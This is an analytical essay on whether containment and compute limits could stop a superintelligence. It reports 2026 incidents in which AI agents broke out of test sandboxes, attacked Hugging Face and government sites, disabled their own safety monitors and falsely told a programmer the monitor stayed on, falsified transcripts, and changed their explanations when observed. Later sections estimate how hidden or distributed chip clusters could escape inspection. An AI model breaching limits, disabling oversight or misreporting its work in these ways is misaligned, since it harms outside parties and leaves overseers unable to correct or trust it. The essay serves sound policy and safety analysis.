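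The agent did little harm, but OpenAI had written down in advance why it thought the run was safe, so the case is a rare test of a stated safety argument. As Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts, the argument had two parts: the model could not reach the internet, and monitoring would detect it if it did. The first part was wrong. The second held up better, since a human reviewer did receive an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, a response that belongs with *Can containment measures stop a superintelligence from being built?*

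A month later, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents, one on 3 October and the other on 6 October. Both were doing internal coding work and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes how one of them then falsely told the programmer that it had left its monitor in place. The incidents harmed no outside service, but Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that the public could already use both models, so this behaviour is not confined to unreleased prototypes in hacking tests. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

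### Two readings

Some of these agents got past barriers that capable laboratories had set, though none was close to being a superintelligence. Pessimists can argue that a superintelligence would therefore get past better barriers too.

Optimists can reply that the laboratories made ordinary mistakes. Several failures came from misconfiguration, the known failures did limited damage, and engineers could act on what they learned from each one.

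The containment failures of 2026 do not prove that stronger containment would fail, because the test environments were not highly secure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both left off safeguards that they apply to their public products. A laboratory trying to confine a superintelligence would presumably take far more care. However, OpenAI had tested its July environment and believed it was good enough, and a laboratory could make the same mistake about a more secure one.

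Parts of the optimistic argument are weaker than they sound. Every known failure was, by definition, discovered by people, but often not by the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that agents had been posting messages on an obscure German wiki, and that the group later identified more affected websites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet.

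The damage seems to have been limited. For example, OpenAI's agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information when they probed US government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). But this was partly luck. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI noticed anything, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

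The argument against containment assumes that people could not recover from a breach. These incidents are also the best available evidence on that premise, and people recovered from all of them. Hugging Face and OpenAI could change credentials and rebuild servers, and AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. Recovery was much easier, however, because the agents were still running on computers that their developers or testers controlled, and were pursuing a test score rather than trying to stay free. Neither would be true of a superintelligence that had copied itself elsewhere and expected people to look for it. The recoveries are therefore reassuring about systems like today's, but provide little evidence about a breach by a superintelligence, where the premise matters most.

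### How much was human error?

If most failures came from human error, better procedures should prevent most of them. Anthropic's three incidents best fit the description of human error, because nobody had checked whether the test machines were offline. AISI's case was partly a matter of judgement. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

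The Hugging Face attack had both kinds of cause. The agents defeated isolation that was working as its designers intended, which no checklist would have prevented. But OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring, and it had given the agents tasks that nobody could complete. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198.

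Even a failure caused entirely by human error is some evidence against containment, because people will also build and run any system that contains a superintelligence. AISI's experience suggests that errors do more harm as AI systems improve. An open connection does little harm when the agent cannot break into anything, but the same mistake with a stronger agent can lead to an attack on a real company. The staff responsible may get no warning that their old habits have become dangerous.

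### How long before anyone noticed?

People can stop a breach only after they notice it, so the delay before detection matters.

| Failure | Began | Tester identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | April (earliest) | 24 July | About three months |
| OpenAI agents gain internet access | 26 May | 19–20 July | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 20 July | Nine or ten days |
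| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | About three days |
| OpenAI training run reaches a chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Five days at most |

The eight weeks in the second row were avoidable. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

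The delays in the table get steadily shorter. This may well be progress, but it could also be because recent failures that take a long time to detect are not yet in the table. If an agent broke out in September and its developer needs three months to notice, nobody will hear of it until December, so a list drawn up in October can include only the September failures that people caught quickly. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Published on 16 October, it reports four further cases, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened.

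### Safeguards and capability

The most important question about containing a superintelligence is whether failure rates fall as safeguards improve or rise as systems become more capable. A growing number of disclosures does not answer it, because calculating a rate requires a count of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents since July, but it has also been searching harder, and in September it began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

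Anthropic's figures give a rate of about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI's give about 1 in 12. The two rates are not comparable because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic still had six failures despite its low rate because it ran so many tests.

AISI's results suggest that the rate of unsanctioned actions depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. More capable models might be more prone to this, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic's own incidents point the other way, since only its newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. A model stopping of its own accord is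 also encouraging evidence about alignment rather than containment.

The evidence that safeguards help is stronger. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

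These results have two weaknesses. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the July attack, so testing them on that attack is weak evidence that they would catch a new one. And part of the 100-fold improvement comes from written instructions, which Suleyman would call asking nicely. The failure of 20 September is a better test, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. The outer barrier and the automatic stop failed, while the alert and the manual stop worked. The result was far milder than July's, but one training run is too little to establish a trend.

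### Missing cases

These figures leave out failures that nobody has found. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI did not respond to questions about it. Some agents also tried to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although the entries were small experiments and easy to spot.

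Most of the detailed evidence comes from the organisations whose safeguards failed. Even METR's investigators covered only dates that OpenAI had chosen. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable, and they did not assess OpenAI's planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents, what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address those causes. The claim that each failure revealed a repairable fault depends on whether the remedies would work, and so far mainly the developers have answered that question.

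## Can containment measures stop a superintelligence from being built?

Containment measures too weak for a superintelligence might still hold the less capable systems that people would use to build one. These precursor systems can already do part of the work of AI research. If developers can control what precursor systems do and who can access them, work could stop before anyone builds a system that no measure would contain.

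Containment measures could help prevent a superintelligence in four ways. Developers could secure the weights of their models so that nobody else can build on them, and limit how much precursor systems take part in AI research. They could set tripwires that halt training when a dangerous ability or a breach appears. Regulators could require evidence that a training run is safe before it continues.

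### Securing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it, and can then train the model further or use it to help build a successor. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, host Rob Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models. Such a law would also limit development, because a company that could not protect its current model would not be allowed to train a more powerful one.

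Without a law of that kind, better security slows the followers but leaves the leading company free to continue. Followers may not need to steal much anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that in September 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

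That gap might widen if the leaders kept their secrets better. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), by Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, argues that much Chinese progress comes from following closely behind American companies. It adds that a company could guard its model weights perfectly and still have its algorithms stolen.

### Limiting AI research by AI

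I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would come from AI systems building their more capable successors with little or no human work, a process AI companies now call recursive self-improvement. A company can hold this process back with an ordinary access limit, denying its newest models the code and computers that its researchers use to develop the next ones. People would still do the research, perhaps with help from older models, but more slowly.

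The size of the slowdown depends on how much AI speeds up research now. Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. More code does not necessarily mean better models, though. The think tank IFP notes that, as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one. A limit on precursor systems might therefore slow developers only a little today but much more later. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

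### Tripwires and safety cases

Even a simple tripwire can be hard to get right, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic stop on 20 September showed. Choosing what a tripwire should measure is even harder.

In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces of text. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

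Perplexity has serious gaps as a tripwire. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without triggering the tripwire. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because those figures come from its internal code.

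For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes to ask mainly whether people can still monitor the models. This is a sensible test, since people can't respond to a danger they can't detect, but it may soon be hard to pass. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that this may become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had already found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to recognise that it was being observed and changed its explanations, though it still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

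With a tripwire, training continues unless something goes wrong. A safety case reverses this default: the developer has to present an argument, with evidence, that the system will not cause harm or escape human control, and has to stop if the argument fails. OpenAI's essay proposes something similar at each capability threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested checkpoints at which a model would need evidence of particular safety properties before a developer could advance or deploy it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

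MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before anyone outside the companies could use the models. A safety case prepared only for a product launch would have come too late to prevent them.

### Did the pauses of 2026 stop anything?

The idea that AI companies would stop themselves suffered a setback in February, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The newsletter Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

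That headline proved premature. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. Axios put the pause at two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

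In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step its leaders later said came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the current-affairs newsletter Moveable Feed, took this as one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour.

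These decisions delayed development but did not halt it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of its first pause. By late November it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196*. OpenAI had therefore taken less than two months to pass the version it shelved. Some of the work on the newer models may predate the September pause, and according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was still unclear in early December whether that pause had ended.

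A delay can still be valuable if a company uses the time well. Brockman told an interviewer that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems. The pauses also show that a company in a close race can stop for a while without a law or treaty requiring it to.

They are weaker evidence that such a company would stop short of superintelligence, because in each case the developer chose when to pause and when its own safeguards were good enough to resume. OpenAI's leaders write that they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But they propose no way to enforce it, and Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise.

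### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development but proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators placed inside the companies, thresholds for further progress, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

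The speed limit would be a waiting period before a powerful new model could help to develop more advanced successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, Common Dreams reports. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

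Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He thinks they would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14 days more harshly. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

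Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations to reach the level that worries him. From this we can calculate the maximum delay that different waiting periods could add. The middle column of the table gives the figures for the case where research and training take no time, so only the waiting periods delay developers.

| Waiting period | Most times a year a model could help build its direct successor | Longest delay over six generations |
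|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | About a year |
| 90 days | 4 | About 18 months |
| Six months | 2 | Three years |

The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay the company by only seven days. Yoon is therefore right that a short wait would slow the industry very little.

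A waiting period also gives people time to find out what is wrong with a model before it influences its successor. In 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within 14 days, but the slowest discoveries of failures that year took two to three months. By this measure, 60 to 90 days is a reasonable minimum.

Westover and Sheffield would go further. Their stopgap proposals include barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, barring them from using any model made after January 2026, and capping the compute they spend on such research. One advantage of these limits is that an inspector would only have to check a date or a quantity, not judge whether a particular model is safe.

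Westover and Sheffield distrust case-by-case approval because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. They expect the result to be "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. Even a perfect test of each deployment would not satisfy them, because companies that wait until the last moment to stop may find that stopping takes longer than expected, and rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Companies might also avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour, such as hacking tests, if a bad result could halt their work.

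Part of OpenAI's safety argument for its September training run proved false, which partly supports them. But because OpenAI had written the argument down, people could later see which part was wrong. A safety case is more useful as a record others can check than as permission to proceed, which is a reason to combine it with a fixed limit.

Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on the companies. Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but objects that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except where catastrophic harm was imminent.

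### Could safety measures make things worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death.

They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
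3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they think the argument works with some other definitions. None of the incidents of 2026 comes close to that number of deaths.

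Whether safety measures reduce harm depends largely on whether failure is certain. Suppose the harm an AI can do doubles every year, starting from 1 unit. Without safety measures, it fails after two years and does 4 units of harm. With them, it fails after five years and does 32 units, eight times as much. If the measures also created a chance that it never fails, they would reduce the expected harm if that chance were greater than seven in eight.

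Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could become reliable enough. People have to write the rules and operate the switches, and they make mistakes. Safety also gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse in safety would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse would cause a worse one.

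These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if people keep building more powerful systems, but they do not show that people must keep building them. Cappelen and colleagues accept that humanity might choose not to, which they list as a reply worth exploring, and they think their argument could support bans on some research or restrictions on hardware. The argument therefore counts against containment measures that help developers continue, but not against those that make them stop, which brings it close to Turchin's conclusion.

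The second premise also has a limit. Above a certain height every fall is fatal, so extra height makes no difference. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, although they suspect that the damage AI could do has no such maximum. If a superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it arrived, delaying it by ten years would give everyone alive ten more years.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the measure. A better sandbox can allow a developer to build more capable models before a serious breach occurs. If OpenAI's sandbox had held in July, the company might not have paused in August, and its first serious breach might have involved a stronger model. A waiting period, by contrast, slows development. If the risk of a breach depends mainly on time, slower development means the breach will involve a weaker model. If the risk depends mainly on capability, the breach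 will involve an equally capable model but happen later.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that safety research can produce only leaky solutions, and that it encourages developers to carry on, believing somebody will find a real solution in time. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some solutions are good enough. Yampolskiy, who is far more pessimistic than Leike, still told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

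A slightly higher chance of building a superintelligence would cancel out the benefit of doubling so small a chance of control. Suppose that without the research there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and a 99% chance that it would be uncontrollable, which makes the total risk 49.5%. If the research cuts the 99% to 98% but raises the chance of building to just over 50.5%, the total risk is unchanged. But if the research raised the chance of control to 50%, it would be worthwhile even if it made a superintelligence much more likely. Hunt's conclusion therefore depends both on his pessimism about the research and on his claim that it encourages developers.

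There is some evidence that safety measures help companies build more capable models. InfoCom reports OpenAI's view that shared safety standards would let companies keep developing such models without penalising the more careful ones. IFP suggests that reducing the risks may be necessary to sustain rapid progress. Both see this as an advantage, but if Cappelen and colleagues are right, it also helps companies build more dangerous systems.

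### Safety research by precursor systems

Turchin claims that containment measures are useful *only* for stopping a superintelligence, but they have another possible use. Developers could keep a precursor system behind barriers and have it work out how to make later systems safe. The barriers would protect people if the system's goals were wrong, and experts would check its results before using them.

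Precursor systems may already be good at some of this work. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This is impressive, but it compares the models with two people on one problem, where progress could be scored. Nobody has a comparable way to score whether a superintelligence would have safe goals.

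Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. They fear a feedback loop in which such systems produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A system good enough to automate safety research could probably also automate capabilities research, so its owners would have to resist using it to get ahead.

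Scher and colleagues' doubts about today's models are also reasons not to trust a precursor system's safety research. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. A model that did the same in safety research might produce a method that passed every available test but did not work. Even a method from an honest model might fail on the harder alignment problems that Scher and colleagues expect in more powerful systems.

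The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes a more ambitious version of the idea, which thezvi describes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Barak wants people to monitor and control AI systems closely enough that aligned ones stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He believes the current path will not achieve this. In thezvi's reading, the plan would also need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Thezvi concludes that the only sound plan is not to build superintelligent AI.

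These objections apply mainly to systems more capable than today's, and to a race in which developers have little time to check the results. They do not rule out a modest use of existing models for safety research, so Turchin's "only" is too strong. This research would not have to compete with prevention, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would keep current AI applications available, and researchers could use them during a halt. The agreement would, however, restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development, and Anthropic's 14-day rule likewise bars a new model only from research on capabilities. Both depend on someone distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, which is difficult when a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a more capable assistant.

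## How would limits on computing power work, and could they be verified?

Most detailed plans for preventing a superintelligence start with compute, because inspectors can count chips but may struggle to tell dangerous research from safe research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for halting or restricting AI development and finds that all of them need substantial control over compute, whether through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing.

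### Why chips?

A frontier training run needs a building full of specialised hardware, whereas a better training method can be sent in an email and a stolen model fits on a few hard drives. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park.

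Few companies can make these chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. According to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, these machines travel in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count only three suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, but Fithian says it still has to buy components abroad.

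The chips are also so expensive that buying them leaves records. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A business that buys hardware on this scale normally reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Engineers can, however, estimate the compute of a planned training run, and inspectors can compare that estimate with the number of chips and the length of the run.

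That comparison is a form of verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Countries that distrust each other would need verification before agreeing to stop.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, is one of the most detailed plans for limiting compute. It would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition with these rules:

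| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would first have to show the coalition's technical staff its code, its training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical staff could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses they judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

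Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train existing models.

The ban on new models is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are over the limit, though neither was the most advanced model of its time. If Astra's 100,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half their maximum speed for four to six months, they performed between 5 and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 500 times the limit.

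Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will get more capability out of the same compute. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the strictest. Another plan bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would allow DeepSeek-V3 but not Astra. The other two, Aguirre's plan and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵. By the rough estimate above, Astra could be above or below 10²⁷, so a ban at that level might not have stopped any model that existed in 2026.

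To verify any limit on computing power, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the MIRI agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, bring it into a declared site and submit a register of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

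Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are. After moving a small cluster to a declared site, its owner could still use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

The coalition would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory where it couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

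Finally, inspectors would check what the declared chips were doing. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun declared computations to see whether the results matched. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers do more with the compute they still had. *How long would a limit on computing power hold?* examines that problem.

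### What sixteen chips can do

The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters how much training one of them could do. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they run at half that speed:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. It would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring should begin, and about four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give half these times, about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as the 16-bit calculations assumed here.

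In a fortnight, the owner of 16 chips could therefore secretly carry out a run that requires approval. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. A banned run on those chips would take years, so few people would attempt it and inspectors would have time to discover it.

The 16-chip rule is much less effective at enforcing the limit on modifying existing models than the ban on large new ones. The same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Its owner could download an open-weight model and train it more than the agreement allows on hardware that nobody monitors.

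### Hidden sites

Anyone willing to break the agreement could also hide a larger cluster. The table combines the same arithmetic with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection. The true times are probably longer than those in the third column, which are based on the assumption that Astra's chips are no faster than H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Astra's training | How visible is the site? |
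|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | Over 400 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | Over 40 years | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 2 to 3 days | About 4 years | Satellites can usually find it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | About 5 months | Difficult to conceal |

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites can use ordinary commercial cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

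A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, and satellite images would probably not reveal it. But the site would need more than 40 years to match Astra's training. Current detection methods therefore can't enforce the limit exactly, but they have a good chance of exposing a project large enough to overtake the leading models. The low limit gives inspectors a margin for error, since someone could exceed it many times over and still be far behind the frontier, but this margin shrinks as developers learn to do more with less compute.

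This reassurance is weaker when a government is doing the hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ownership records are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, which is still ten times as many as Astra needed.

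Those million chips are probably spread among many owners. Running them all in one place would take about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study.

A government searching its own territory has better tools than satellites. It can read sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their clusters. If the government itself is cheating, other countries would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues call it a significant challenge to give one country justified confidence that another has no secret project.

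*The Closing Window* (2026) judges it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Each year without a register therefore adds to the number of chips that would have to be found after sale.

### Small clusters and smuggled chips

A developer could divide a training run among many small sites instead of hiding one large one. The MIRI agreement forbids this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, but enforcing the rule depends on detecting that the sites are connected.

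The links between chips used to be conspicuous during training, because the chips had to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Newer methods need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, but the trend undermines proposals to limit the speed of links between chips.

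Cost and manpower are still obstacles. If splitting up the work wasted no computing time, 63 clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $32 million at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. To match Astra's training compute within a year, a developer would need about 2,600 clusters and $1.3 billion worth of chips. It would also have to find electricity, buildings and staff for all of them without anyone informing the inspectors.

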